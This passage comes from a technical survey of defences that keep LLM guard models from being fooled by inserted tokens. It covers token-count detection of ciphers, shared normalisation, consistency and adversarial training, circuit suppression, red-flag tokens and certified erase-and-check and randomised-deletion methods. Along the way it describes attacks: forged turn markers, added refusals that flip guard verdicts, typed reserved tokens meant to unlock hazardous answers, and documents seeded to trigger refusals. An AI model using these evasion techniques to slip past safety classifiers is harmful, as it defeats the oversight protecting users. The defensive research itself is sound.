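However, the guarantee doesn't cover identifiers that callers supply directly, persuasion in plain language, or the plain-text delimiters inside many guard templates. The characters of a forged marker still reach the model, whereas stripping removes them. Stripping cut the success rate of forged user turns to 74.6 per cent, compared with 92.8 per cent under nameless tokenization. An attacker may also find an ordinary token whose vector resembles a marker's, as Zhan and colleagues did on three of four model families.

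### Detecting unusual text by its token count

Instead of repairing edited text, an operator can look for signs of editing and block it. Tokenizers encode common words as single tokens and break unfamiliar strings into short pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use this to detect enciphered prompts by their average number of characters per token:

CPT = number of characters / number of tokens

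In their example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns an English passage of 613 characters into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token (CPT). Enciphered with a simple letter substitution, the same passage takes 294 tokens, and the CPT falls to 2.1. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the plain version and flags the enciphered one.

The researchers tested about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. With a separate threshold for each of four tokenizers, accuracy was between 99.7 and 99.9 per cent. Five sixths of the test prompts were encoded, which makes the filter look slightly better than it is. For each tokenizer, accuracy was identical on four of the five encodings, which suggests that the errors there were the same ordinary prompts, wrongly flagged each time. If so, the filter flags roughly 0.4 to 1.2 per cent of ordinary prompts. By comparison, Anthropic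 set one of its classifiers to refuse 0.1 per cent of user conversations.

The method works less well on Chinese and Arabic, which naturally have fewer characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan added a second tokenizer to recognise such scripts, but they did not test enciphered text written in them.

A few inserted tokens are also hard to detect this way. Adding ten one-character tokens to the passage above brings it to 623 characters and 138 tokens, so its CPT is still 4.5. The researchers suggest computing the average over a sliding window of about five tokens, which would reveal a short unusual stretch. But each window adds another chance of a false alarm, and they report no error rate for this version.

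The filter should do better against heavy character edits. In Khan and P's tests, the loss of correct answers closely tracked the number of tokens that such edits added, so the most damaging edits are also the easiest to detect by counting tokens.

### Giving the classifier and the model the same text

A classifier's verdict applies only to the text it read. If the classifier reads the normalised text N(x) but the protected model reads the original x, anything N deletes reaches the model unchecked. If the classifier reads x and the model reads N(x), normalisation can restore harmful words that the classifier failed to recognise.

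Sending N(x) to both closes this gap, but then any damage from cleaning affects the model's answer too. A Persian speaker who asks about bodies could get an answer about loneliness. One compromise is to give both models lightly normalised text and let the classifier score a strictly normalised copy as well:

score = max(f(N_light(x)), f(N_strict(x)))

The message passes only if both scores fall below the threshold. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages in each version, checking both versions flags at most 2 per cent of them. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw and normalised text, raising an alert if invisible or control characters have disappeared, and logging everything that normalisation removes.

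The same string can carry different information to two models if their tokenizers differ. The tokenizer for lower-case BERT removes capitalization and accents, while most chat models keep both. A chat model may also be able to decode text that the guard was never trained to decode. Zychlinski and Kainan point out that a guard may have been trained on different data from the model it protects. *Unvalidated Trust* suggests testing whether the two tokenizers handle invisible characters, text-direction controls and look-alikes the same way.

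The guard may also read less of the message than the model does, which *Prompt Overflow* (2026) identifies as a weakness. Laya, for example, reads at most 512 tokens, which is about 2,450 characters at 4.8 characters per token but only about 1,070 at 2.1. A character count can't guarantee that a message fits, so the operator has to count tokens with the guard's own tokenizer. They should reject a message that is too long or check it in parts instead of silently cutting it off.

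Choosing a guard from the same family as the chat model reduces these differences, since the two often share a tokenizer. A probe avoids them because it has no tokenizer of its own. On online platforms, the normalised text should match what people see on screen. Replacing look-alike letters makes more sense there than in a chatbot, whose model may treat a letter and its look-alike differently.

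## Training classifiers and models to ignore irrelevant tokens

Normalisation can't safely delete an inserted refusal sentence, because many ordinary texts legitimately contain similar sentences. The classifier itself has to learn that such a sentence shouldn't change the verdict. Developers can train it on edited inputs through random augmentation, adversarial training or consistency training.

### Three training objectives

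Let x be an input with the correct label y, f the classifier, and S(x) the set of permitted versions of x, including x itself. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Random augmentation samples versions from S(x) and minimises the average loss:

average over x of [ average over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

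Adversarial training minimises the worst loss over the same set:

average over x of [ maximum over x′ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

Suppose an input has ten permitted versions, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90 per cent on nine of them and 5 per cent on the tenth. The losses are about 0.1 and 3.0, so the average is 0.39 but the maximum is 3.0. Random augmentation may rarely sample the damaging version, whereas adversarial training concentrates on it. In practice S(x) is too large to check completely, so adversarial training relies on a search and protects best against the kinds of edit the search finds.

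Consistency training needs no labels. A frozen copy of the original classifier, f₀, reads the unedited input, and training penalises the new classifier for giving a different output on the edited one:

average over x of [ average over x′ in S(x) of D(f₀(x), f(x′)) ]

D measures how much two outputs differ. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over the possible outputs, where p and q are the two probabilities assigned to each. It is zero when the probabilities agree.

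Consistency training and adversarial training would treat the programmer's harmless question about killing a process differently. The guard gave the question an "unsafe" probability of 0.82, and an edit lowered this to 0.48. Consistency training would push the edited score back towards 0.82 and restore the false alarm, so it can make a guard's verdicts more stable without making them more accurate. Adversarial training uses the correct label, "safe", so it would select the unedited question, which has the higher loss (1.7 against 0.65), and lower its score.

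### Consistency across tokenizations

Wolf and colleagues used consistency training to make chat models respond the same way however the prompt is split into tokens. For each prompt, they sampled eight retokenizations, which averaged 3.6 times as many tokens as the canonical version. A frozen reference model received the canonical prompt and generated a response of up to 128 tokens. The model being trained then received each retokenized prompt followed by the same response. The team summed the KL divergences between the two models' next-token probabilities over every position in the response.

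Only the two retokenizations with the largest disagreements counted towards the loss:

L = (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3

Here d₁ and d₂ are the two largest disagreements, and d₀ is the student's disagreement with the reference on the canonical prompt. Including d₀ keeps the student's normal behaviour from drifting.

Choosing the retokenizations with the largest disagreements resembles adversarial training, but it made no detectable difference to robustness. A model trained equally on all eight retokenizations was just as hard to attack. The selection mainly saves computation, since the student trains on three versions of each prompt instead of nine.

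The team also tested representation matching, which compares the models' residual-stream vectors instead of their output probabilities. One form compares the vectors in every layer, but only at the last token of the prompt.

All these methods retokenize only the prompt. This doesn't change the prompt's text, so the right response stays the same. Retokenizing the response would make the student predict which of several equivalent token sequences the software had picked at random. If four sequences are equally likely, even a perfect model can give each a probability of only one quarter, which adds at least log 4, or about 1.39, to the loss. Wolf and colleagues prove that this extra loss is at least the entropy of the tokenizer's random choice, and that retokenizing only the prompt adds none.

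Training on retokenized responses also teaches a model to write oddly split text. In one such model, 92 per cent of the output tokens differed from the canonical tokenization, compared with less than 0.1 per cent when only the prompts were retokenized. A guard model's response is just its label, so developers could easily edit only the input during training.

### What consistency training achieved

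The training data for OLMo-2-7B mixed 320 harmful prompts with several thousand benign instructions. The team then ran a new search for damaging retokenizations against each trained model, using 200 held-out harmful prompts. This is a harder test than reusing retokenizations that had worked on the original model.

| Training of OLMo-2-7B | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0 |
| Canonical prompts only | 32.5 |
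| Retokenized benign prompts only | 31.5 |
| Retokenized harmful and benign prompts, 1.3 times as many tokens | 16.5 |
| Retokenized harmful and benign prompts, 3.6 times as many tokens | 2.0 |

Training on benign prompts removed about three quarters of the final-layer distance between the internal vectors of retokenized harmful prompts and those of their canonical counterparts. But a probe for refusal still failed on about two thirds of the attacked prompts, even though the reference model already refused canonical harmful prompts. Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse 46.5 per cent of ordinary instructions.

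Training on more retokenizations of each prompt did not make up for having fewer prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, the team cut the number of training prompts to an eighth and sampled eight times as many retokenizations of each. With random sampling of responses, attack success rose from 2.2 to 20.6 per cent. When the team cut the prompts without adding retokenizations, it rose only to 6.0 per cent. Representation matching at the end of the prompt and along the response was much less sensitive to the number of prompts. Developers who train a guard on many edited copies of a few examples could have the same problem.

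All the trained models lost some general ability. The table shows the change in their scores, in percentage points, on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Model and what training matched | Knowledge | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, output probabilities | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B, vectors at end of prompt | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
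| Llama-3.2-3B, output probabilities | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, vectors at end of prompt | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, output probabilities | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, vectors at end of prompt | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

Training models to match output probabilities also had varied effects on how often they refused safe prompts that sound harmful. After training, the refusal rate rose from 6 to 19 per cent on Llama, fell from 7 to 4 per cent on Gemma, and barely changed on OLMo, from 6.5 to 6.8 per cent.

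A guard doesn't need to solve mathematics problems, so some of these losses would matter less for it. The equivalent loss for a guard would be lower accuracy on unedited text.

### Training guard models on edited text

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, applied consistency training to guard models. They had a small language model paraphrase chatbot responses and discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A guard then scored how likely each paraphrase was to be safe, and training pulled the scores p₁ to pₙ towards a shared target t:

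L = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − t|

The choice of training target matters because a guard that labels everything safe is perfectly consistent. Using the average score as the target reduced flips, but it also raised scores and lowered benchmark accuracy by about 1 per cent. With some guards, this left no responses in the group rated confidently unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos instead chose a target near the main cluster of scores. They used the 25th percentile if the guard scored a few paraphrases as unusually safe, the 75th if it scored a few as unusually unsafe, and about the 40th otherwise.

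Training reduced the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase flipped the label from 44.5 to 24.7 per cent on Llama Guard 3 8B and from 27.9 to 9.1 per cent on Granite Guardian 3.1 8B. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by about two points for both models. The flip rates are averages across three groups of responses, those the guard had rated confidently safe, ambiguous or confidently unsafe. Each group has equal weight regardless of its size, so the averages don't show how often a typical response flips. Before training, Llama Guard flipped on only 0.25 per cent of the responses it had rated confidently safe, but on 83 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

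*DARWIN* uses adversarial training instead. Its guard starts from Qwen3Guard and trains against a program that disguises prompts while trying to preserve their intent. For each prompt, the program stops at the first disguise that makes the guard err, or keeps the last one if none does. Training then minimises the loss on both the disguised prompt x̃ and the original x:

L = average of ℓ(f(x̃), y) + λ × average of ℓ(f(x), y)

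The weight λ is 1, so performance on ordinary and disguised prompts counts equally. The program disguises benign prompts too, because otherwise the guard could learn to treat any strange formatting as a sign of harm.

The resulting guard caught 95.0 per cent of harmful inputs on average across nine benchmarks and passed nearly all the benign ones across six datasets. It also did better than the comparison guards on two sets of harmless prompts designed to provoke false alarms. These are good results, but they don't measure how often inserted tokens flip a verdict. The disguises also alter an input much more than irrelevant tokens do, so the benchmarks can't show how much the training helps against a few inserted characters.

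### Removing a learned shortcut

Developers can try to switch off the parts of a guard that cause a known mistake instead of retraining the whole guard. Feng and colleagues did this for a guard that associated refusals with the label "unharmful". They froze the guard's weights and learned an on/off gate for each attention head and each feed-forward neuron.

Training compared two versions of the guard. One kept only the components whose gates were on, and had to reproduce the original guard's correct outputs. The other kept only the components whose gates were off, and had to reproduce the wrong verdicts on responses with an added refusal. The combined loss was

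L = 10 × L_correct + L_shortcut + 10 × L_size

where L_size penalises the number of components in the second group. The team then permanently disabled those components, which made up between 0.7 and 8.6 per cent of the total. Each guard needed at most 450 examples and a few hours on a single graphics processor.

Across seven guards, the average detection failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.39 to 3.44 per cent for responses with the refusal at the start. WildGuard's rate fell the most, from 37.7 to 2.9 per cent. GuardReasoner 1B still failed on 11.7 per cent of the responses, down from 21.7. The guards' average F1 score for recognising genuine refusals hardly changed, going from 87.1 to 86.6.

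The average F1 score for harm also stayed almost the same, but the kinds of error changed. The guards caught more harmful responses after the edit, 76.7 per cent on average compared with 71.6, so some must also have produced more false alarms. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the published scores imply that false alarms rose from about 79 to 168 among 1,406 harmless responses. A stricter guard's verdict is harder to flip, so greater strictness probably explains part of that model's improvement. On Qwen3Guard 8B, however, flips fell from 17 to zero while false alarms stayed at about 70.

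The shortcut seems to depend on both attention heads and neurons. Disabling only heads in WildGuard left a failure rate of 16.0 per cent. Disabling only neurons eliminated the failures but cut the F1 score for harm from 75.9 to 41.6, so the guard was no longer useful. Disabling some of each largely avoided both problems.

Broader training data may prevent the shortcut from forming, as Aegis2 seems to have done for the two Nemotron guards. Suppression is useful for guards that already exist, but the developer first has to identify the shortcut and find examples of it. Using broader data requires less knowledge of the exact failure, but the developer has to retrain the guard.

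Adding refusals to harmful training responses while keeping the label "harmful" would be a more direct remedy than Aegis2's varied safe responses. This ordinary data augmentation would supply the examples that WildGuard's training data lacks. Feng and colleagues did not train a guard model this way.

### Giving a reserved token a safety meaning

Models can also be trained to use a reserved token rather than ignore it. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained chat models to act as their own classifiers by outputting a reserved "red flag" token whenever their response was harmful. The service checks the token's probability as the model writes and can block the response before the user sees it.

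During training, the researchers inserted the flag at a random position i in a harmful response. The flag loss rewards the model for predicting the token at any position j from a minimum k up to i:

L_flag = −Σ log p(flag | prompt, response before j)

Two KL terms keep the model's other outputs close to the original model's, one for the text after the flag and one for harmless conversations. This method changes little besides the probability of one token, whereas refusal training has to replace a whole harmful answer with a different one.

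The researchers counted a defence as successful if the model refused or the flag's probability exceeded a threshold. The models blocked nearly all attacks in which someone wrote the start of the model's response or sampled many responses. The flag remained reliable in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, although training had used only single exchanges. It was less reliable when attackers could alter the model's internal vectors, but such attackers control the model and can ignore the flag.

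An inserted token could still suppress the flag by lowering its probability below the threshold. The thresholds were very low, at 0.001 for two models and 0.01 for the third. An edit would have to reduce the flag's log-odds by about 6.9 to lower its probability from 0.5 to 0.001. Xhonneux and colleagues did not test adding optimised text to prompts, because it had failed to break the original Llama model.

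Token Inoculation uses a reserved token to control whether a model answers hazardous questions. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, placed a new token before hazardous sentences in biology texts and continued pre-training a model on the marked texts. They then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the operator's software supplied the token in the assistant's turn, and to refuse the same questions without it. The software never supplies the token in normal service, so the model should refuse.

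This makes the inserted token an obvious target, since a user might type it to unlock the answers. In the tests, typing it in the user's message made the models refuse more often. The table shows refusal rates in per cent:

| Model and questions | No token | Typed, reserved identifier | Typed, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, hazardous biology | 86.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign virology | 25.3 | 38.0 | 77.7 |
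| Llama 3.1-8B, hazardous biology | 78.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, benign virology | 24.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, subjects outside science | 0.5 | 99.2 | 21.8 |
| Phi-4-14B, hazardous biology | 85.0 | 94.9 | 90.3 |
| Phi-4-14B, benign virology | 15.7 | 45.2 | 26.5 |

The models did not learn to ignore the typed token. It raised refusals of benign questions more than refusals of hazardous ones, and Llama refused nearly everything. Someone could exploit this by placing the token in a document that others ask the model about. The protection also depends on where the token appears, because supplying it in the assistant's turn removed almost all refusals. An operator would therefore need a tokenizer that prevents users from forging reserved markers.

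The ordinary-token spelling caused more refusals than the reserved identifier on Qwen but fewer on Phi-4, so the identifier had no consistent effect. These results show that an inserted reserved token can greatly change a model's refusals after special training, but they provide little evidence about guards without such training.

### Edits outside the training set

The main objection to all these methods is that a model may learn to ignore only the edits in its training data. Young found that Qwen3Guard did much worse on new prompts, which is some reason to worry, but experiments on new kinds of edit are a better test.

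Training on one kind of perturbation can give some protection against another. When Wolf and colleagues randomly replaced eight characters in each harmful prompt, the original OLMo's rate of unsafe responses rose from zero to 19.5 per cent. After consistency training on retokenized prompts, which included no character changes, the rate was at most 1 per cent. The benign-only model's rate was 26.5 per cent, higher than the original's.

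The suppression method also worked beyond its training examples. Feng and colleagues trained only on refusals at the start of responses, but the average failure rate for refusals at the end fell from 12.2 to 2.8 per cent. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used in training, the rate for refusals at the start fell from 17.0 to 4.0 per cent. These tests used the same three refusal sentences as the training, so they show that the method transfers to new positions and datasets, but they do not test new wording.

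Transfer was much weaker when an attack added optimised text to the prompt:

| Attack success with added text (%) | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.5 | 41.0 | 46.5 |
| Matching output probabilities | 81.6 | 22.5 | 73.5 |
| Matching vectors at end of prompt | 45.5 | 17.0 | 24.5 |

Matching output probabilities made two of the three models easier to attack. Matching vectors helped all three, but part of Gemma's apparent robustness came from damage to the model. Under attack, 41 per cent of its responses were meaningless text, such as a single repeated token, which the team did not count as successful attacks. Even without an attack, 29 per cent of its answers to safe prompts were meaningless.

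Results for optimised character edits were also mixed. Matching output probabilities reduced attack success on all three models, but only from 50.0 to 41.6 per cent on OLMo. Matching vectors at the end of the prompt raised attack success on Gemma from 8.5 to 15.5 per cent.

Guard models show similar limits. Pinneri and Louizos tested their guards on paraphrases in styles absent from the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. After training, Llama Guard's flip rate fell from 58.3 to 37.0 per cent for responses it had confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6.5 to 10.0 per cent for those it had confidently rated safe. Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate for responses it had confidently rated safe also rose, from 18.9 to 26.9 per cent. These figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the gains generalise.

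Training on one kind of edit seems to transfer best to edits that disturb the input in a similar way. Retokenization and character changes both break familiar words into unusual pieces, whereas added text leaves the words intact and gives the model more to process. Training on one kind of edit is weak evidence of protection against another, and it can make a model more vulnerable.

Developers who want a guard to ignore inserted reserved tokens should train it on both harmful and harmless inputs that contain them. They should reserve some kinds of edit for testing only, and test with a new search against the finished guard. Even a good result would cover only the edits the search tried.

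## Guarantees against a limited number of inserted tokens

A certificate is a proof that no edit up to a stated size can change the verdict on a given input. Unlike training, it also covers edits that nobody has tried. The stated size is usually small, and the proof often takes hundreds or thousands of classifier runs.

### What a certificate covers

The usual measure of size is edit distance, the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one token sequence into another. A classifier f has a certificate of radius r at an input x if

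f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within edit distance r of x

Against someone who can only add tokens, x′ has to range only over the sequences made by inserting up to r tokens into x.

Nobody could test every possible insertion to guarantee that none flips a classifier's verdict. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so inserting three tokens into the nine tokens of "How do I kill a tokenizer process?" can produce about 6 quadrillion different sequences.

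A high test score does not guarantee that a filter will withstand inserted tokens. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. The filter caught all 120 harmful prompts in the test set, but its detection rate fell to zero when an automated search added 12 tokens to harmful prompts.

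### Erase-and-check

The same team's remedy, erase-and-check, runs the unchanged filter on the message and on every version of it with up to d tokens erased. If the filter flags any of these, the procedure flags the message.

Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let Q be the same prompt with k tokens inserted, where k is at most d. Erasing those k tokens from Q gives P back. The procedure tries every way of erasing up to d tokens, so P is among the versions it classifies, even though the procedure doesn't identify which tokens were inserted. Because the filter flags P, the procedure flags Q.

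This argument applies to any inserted tokens, including reserved tokens, full stops, random strings and strings found by a search. The share of unedited harmful prompts that the filter catches is a lower bound on the share that erase-and-check catches after up to d insertions, so researchers can calculate the guarantee without any attacked prompts.

The guarantee covers only harmful prompts, so someone can still add tokens to a harmless prompt and get it flagged. Kumar and colleagues think people are unlikely to try this, since users gain nothing from having their own prompts refused. But someone might gain from adding tokens to a document so that a chatbot refuses other people's questions about it.

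### What it costs to allow tokens anywhere

How many versions the procedure has to check depends on where the added tokens may be. If they all come at the end, it only has to erase from the end, one token at a time. If they form a single block somewhere in the message, it has to erase every block of up to d tokens. If they may be scattered, it has to erase every possible set. For a received message of 30 tokens and d = 3, the scattered case needs

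1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526

checks: the message itself, 30 versions with one token missing, 435 with two missing and 4,060 with three missing.

| Where the added tokens may be | Checks for 30 tokens, d = 3 | Checks for 30 tokens, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 88 | 411 |
| Scattered | 4,526 | more than 1 billion |

In the scattered case, long messages require an impractical number of checks even for small d. A message of 1,000 tokens needs about 167 million checks for d = 3.

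More checks also produce more false positives, because a mistaken flag on any one version blocks a harmless message. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of versions, and these errors were independent, a harmless 30-token message would be blocked 0.4 per cent of the time with 4 checks, 8 per cent with 88 and 99 per cent with 4,526. Real errors are far from independent, since the versions differ by only a few tokens, so the false positive rate rises more slowly than this.

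Erasing tokens can also make a harmless message look harmful. Without "token", "izer" and "process", the programmer's question reads "How do I kill a?" A filter that flags this fragment is arguably correct, but erase-and-check then blocks the programmer's original question.

### Results from 2023

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. The first was Llama 2, a general chat model prompted to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It caught 92 per cent of 520 harmful prompts, so its certified rate is also 92 per cent. The second, the DistilBERT filter, had a certified rate of 100 per cent. For tokens added at the end and d = 20, Llama 2 passed 97 per cent of safe prompts and DistilBERT passed 98 per cent.

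DistilBERT was also fast enough for the harder cases. The table gives its results on 120 safe prompts.

| Where the added tokens may be | d | Safe prompts passed (%) | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one block anywhere | 10 | 98.3 | 0.28 |
| In one block anywhere | 30 | 98.3 | 0.30 |
| Scattered | 2 | 100 | 0.32 |
| Scattered | 4 | 100 | 4.59 |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2 | 28.11 |

False positives barely rose with DistilBERT, probably because its training data included erased versions of safe prompts labeled "safe". Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy on safe prompts fell faster as d grew.

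These figures are mostly of historical interest. The safe prompts, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie, came from ChatGPT and were easy to tell from harmful ones. They averaged only 14 tokens, so raising d from 10 to 30 added few tokens to erase and took almost no extra time. A test with longer prompts, and with harmless ones that contain words like "kill", would be much harder.

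The team also offered variants that need less computation but have no proven guarantee. Checking a random 30 per cent of the versions caught more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts with up to 20 optimised tokens at the end, and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another variant repeatedly erases the token whose removal raises the "harmful" score most. It caught over 94 per cent of harmful prompts after nine rounds, and wrongly flagged less than 4 per cent of safe prompts.

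### Deleting tokens at random

Randomised deletion keeps the number of versions manageable by sampling them. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for detecting malicious software, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to text. The system makes many copies of the input, deletes each token in each copy independently with probability p, classifies what is left of each copy, and takes a majority vote.

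Let m be the probability that a randomly thinned copy of the original text gets the right label. Now someone inserts r tokens. In any one copy, all r of them disappear with probability p^r. When that happens, what remains is a randomly thinned copy of the original, which gets the right label with probability m. The deletions are independent, so the two probabilities multiply:

probability of the right label after r insertions ≥ m × p^r

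This is a lower bound because copies that keep some of the inserted tokens may get the right label too. With two labels, the right one wins the vote as long as the bound stays above one half. For m = 0.98 and p = 0.9,

0.98 × 0.9^6 ≈ 0.521 and 0.98 × 0.9^7 ≈ 0.469

so the method certifies 6 insertions but not 7.

Both papers prove a more general bound. If the attacker inserts a tokens, deletes b and substitutes s, the probability is at least

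p^(a − b) × (m − 1 + p^(s + b))

which reduces to m × p^a when there are only insertions. (The table of radii in *RS-Del* counts edits from the altered text back to the original, so an attacker's insertions appear there as deletions.) The bound also explains the published results. Even a perfect m of 1 can certify at most 6 insertions at p = 0.9 and 68 at p = 0.99. On one of the malware datasets, the median certified radii for edits of any kind were exactly 6 and 68 bytes, so the typical file reached the ceiling.

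In practice, the system has to estimate m. For text, Huang and colleagues classified 1,000 thinned copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to find a value that m exceeds with 95 per cent confidence. The certificate therefore has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

### Votes that fall short of a majority

An operator who worries mainly about missed harm can flag a message on fewer than half of the votes. If one "unsafe" vote in ten is enough, the condition becomes 0.98 × 0.9^r > 0.1, and the certificate covers 21 insertions instead of 6. However, harmless messages are then also blocked if more than a tenth of their copies are flagged. In malware detection, lowering the threshold raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to as much as 582, with no loss of accuracy. Erase-and-check uses the lowest possible threshold, so a single "unsafe" vote flags the message.

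The calculation so far starts from the original text, which the operator never sees. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) point out in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that the operator has to reason backwards from the received message, and that the reverse of an insertion is a deletion. Suppose 98 per cent of the thinned copies of a received message are labelled "safe". If someone had inserted r tokens, at most 0.02 / p^r of the original's copies could be labelled "unsafe". At p = 0.9, this bound stays below one half for up to 30 insertions.

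A lopsided vote on a received message is therefore much stronger evidence than a narrow one. Ten insertions might swing the majority on a harmful prompt that started with 98 per cent of its copies labelled "unsafe", but at least 34 per cent would still get that label, so an operator who sends divided votes for review would catch it.

### Why short prompts are a problem

Raising p to 0.99 certifies 66 insertions for the same m of 0.98, because 0.98 × 0.99^66 ≈ 0.505. But it also deletes 99 per cent of the classifier's input.

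| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions certified when m = 0.98 | 6 | 66 |
| Tokens left of a 30-token prompt, on average | 3 | 0.3 |
| Chance that nothing is left of it | 4% | 74% |
| Shortest harmful prompt that can reach m = 0.98 | 38 tokens | 390 tokens |

In the last row, the classifier is assumed to label an empty text "safe", which it must do for short harmless prompts to pass. At p = 0.99, at most 26 per cent of the copies of a harmful 30-token prompt would then be labelled "unsafe", so the prompt would pass the majority vote even if nobody had edited it.

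Malware files can withstand such heavy deletion because they often contain hundreds of thousands of bytes. On the dataset with the median radius of 68, the detector was 98.1 per cent accurate at p = 0.99, compared with 98.9 per cent without deletion. Texts are usually much shorter, so they can withstand less deletion. In *CERT-ED*, the median radius was 2 words for news items that averaged 38 words, and 8 words for satirical and genuine news articles that averaged 385.

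Factors other than length also mattered. Film reviews averaged 231 words, about the same as the emails in a spam dataset, but their median radius was 2 words, compared with 6 for the emails. Accuracy on the reviews also fell by 5.2 points, the largest loss of the five datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not", which random deletion easily removes. Random deletion would presumably cause the same problem for a request that is harmful because of one phrase.

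### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A fixed p is a compromise between long and short texts. In *AdaptDel* (November 2025), Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) let it rise with the number of words n:

deletion rate = the larger of p_min and 1 − k/n

For the film reviews, p_min was 0.9 and k was 23. A 100-word review still loses 90 per cent of its words. A 1,000-word review loses 97.7 per cent, which leaves about 23 words on average instead of 100. This raises the maximum number of insertions a certificate could cover from 6 to roughly 29.

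The simple proof no longer works, because inserting words lengthens the text, which changes the deletion rate. AdaptDel instead uses a bound that holds for any pair of deletion rates. The program applies this bound to every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and increases the radius until the guarantee fails. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best k for each group.

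| Dataset | Mean radius, fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ | Accuracy, fixed rate → AdaptDel+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 58.6 → 56.2 |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 | 88.3 → 88.1 |
| Spam emails | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 | 97.8 → 96.9 |
| Unreliable news | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 | 98.2 → 95.1 |

The paper reports an average gain of more than 50 per cent in the mean radius. Most of it comes from AdaptDel+ on the last two datasets, where the radius more than doubled, a gain of six or seven words. AdaptDel alone improved on the fixed rate by 14 to 32 per cent. The paper also reports that the number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each additional word that a certificate covers multiplies this number by more than the size of the vocabulary, so even a small increase in the radius makes it grow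 enormously.

Although AdaptDel gives larger certificates, it did only about as well as the fixed rate against five established attacks on text classifiers. A certificate is a lower limit on robustness, and raising it need not change how the classifier performs against attacks that were already failing or that go well beyond the limit.

### Making certificates cheaper

With RoBERTa, a fairly small encoder, as the classifier, AdaptDel and AdaptDel+ took about 1.8 to 4.1 seconds to certify one text on a data-centre graphics processor. A guard model with several billion parameters needs at least 50 milliseconds per input, so 5,000 runs one after another would take more than four minutes. Thinned copies are short and a server can process many at once, which would shorten this, but certifying every message in a busy chatbot would still take far too much computation.

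Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the certification step to a single run by weakening the guarantee. They compute the full certificate for a few hundred sample texts and use the results to set a confidence threshold. New texts above the threshold count as certified. On the news-topic dataset, where they allowed only insertions, this approved fewer texts than the full method:

| Insertions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
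|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate (% of texts) | 98.5 | 89.3 | 77.9 | 61.8 | 38.8 | 14.6 |
| Single-run version (% of texts) | 100.0 | 70.7 | 45.2 | 23.9 | 10.3 | 4.5 |

The weaker guarantee is that, on average over all future inputs, at most 5 per cent will be approved even though an edit has flipped the label. This suits moderation poorly because, if 1 per cent of messages are harmful, every one could be wrongly approved without breaking the 5 per cent limit. The method also assumes that attackers do not influence which original texts arrive, but someone who wants harmful help chooses what to ask. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest uses such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

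### Whether any of this covers a current guard

As of early December 2026, no published certificate appears to cover a current guard model such as Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard or WildGuard. Researchers have tested randomised deletion on malware, news topics, reviews, spam and unreliable news. Spam and unreliable news are the closest to content moderation, but none of these datasets has labels for whether a prompt or a chatbot's response is harmful.

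The most closely related work is *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026). It fine-tunes a language model to answer "safe" or "harmful" from a random subset of a prompt's tokens, combines many of these answers, and abstains when they are too uncertain. Its certified radius is measured in changes to the tokens that carry content. The method sets structural tokens apart before it samples, so the certificate does not directly address an inserted turn marker.

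*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) concerns SmoothLLM, a defence that runs a chat model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt. The paper's certificate assumes that once at least k characters of an attacker's added text have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. The estimate of ε has to come from known attacks, so a new kind of attack could invalidate the guarantee.

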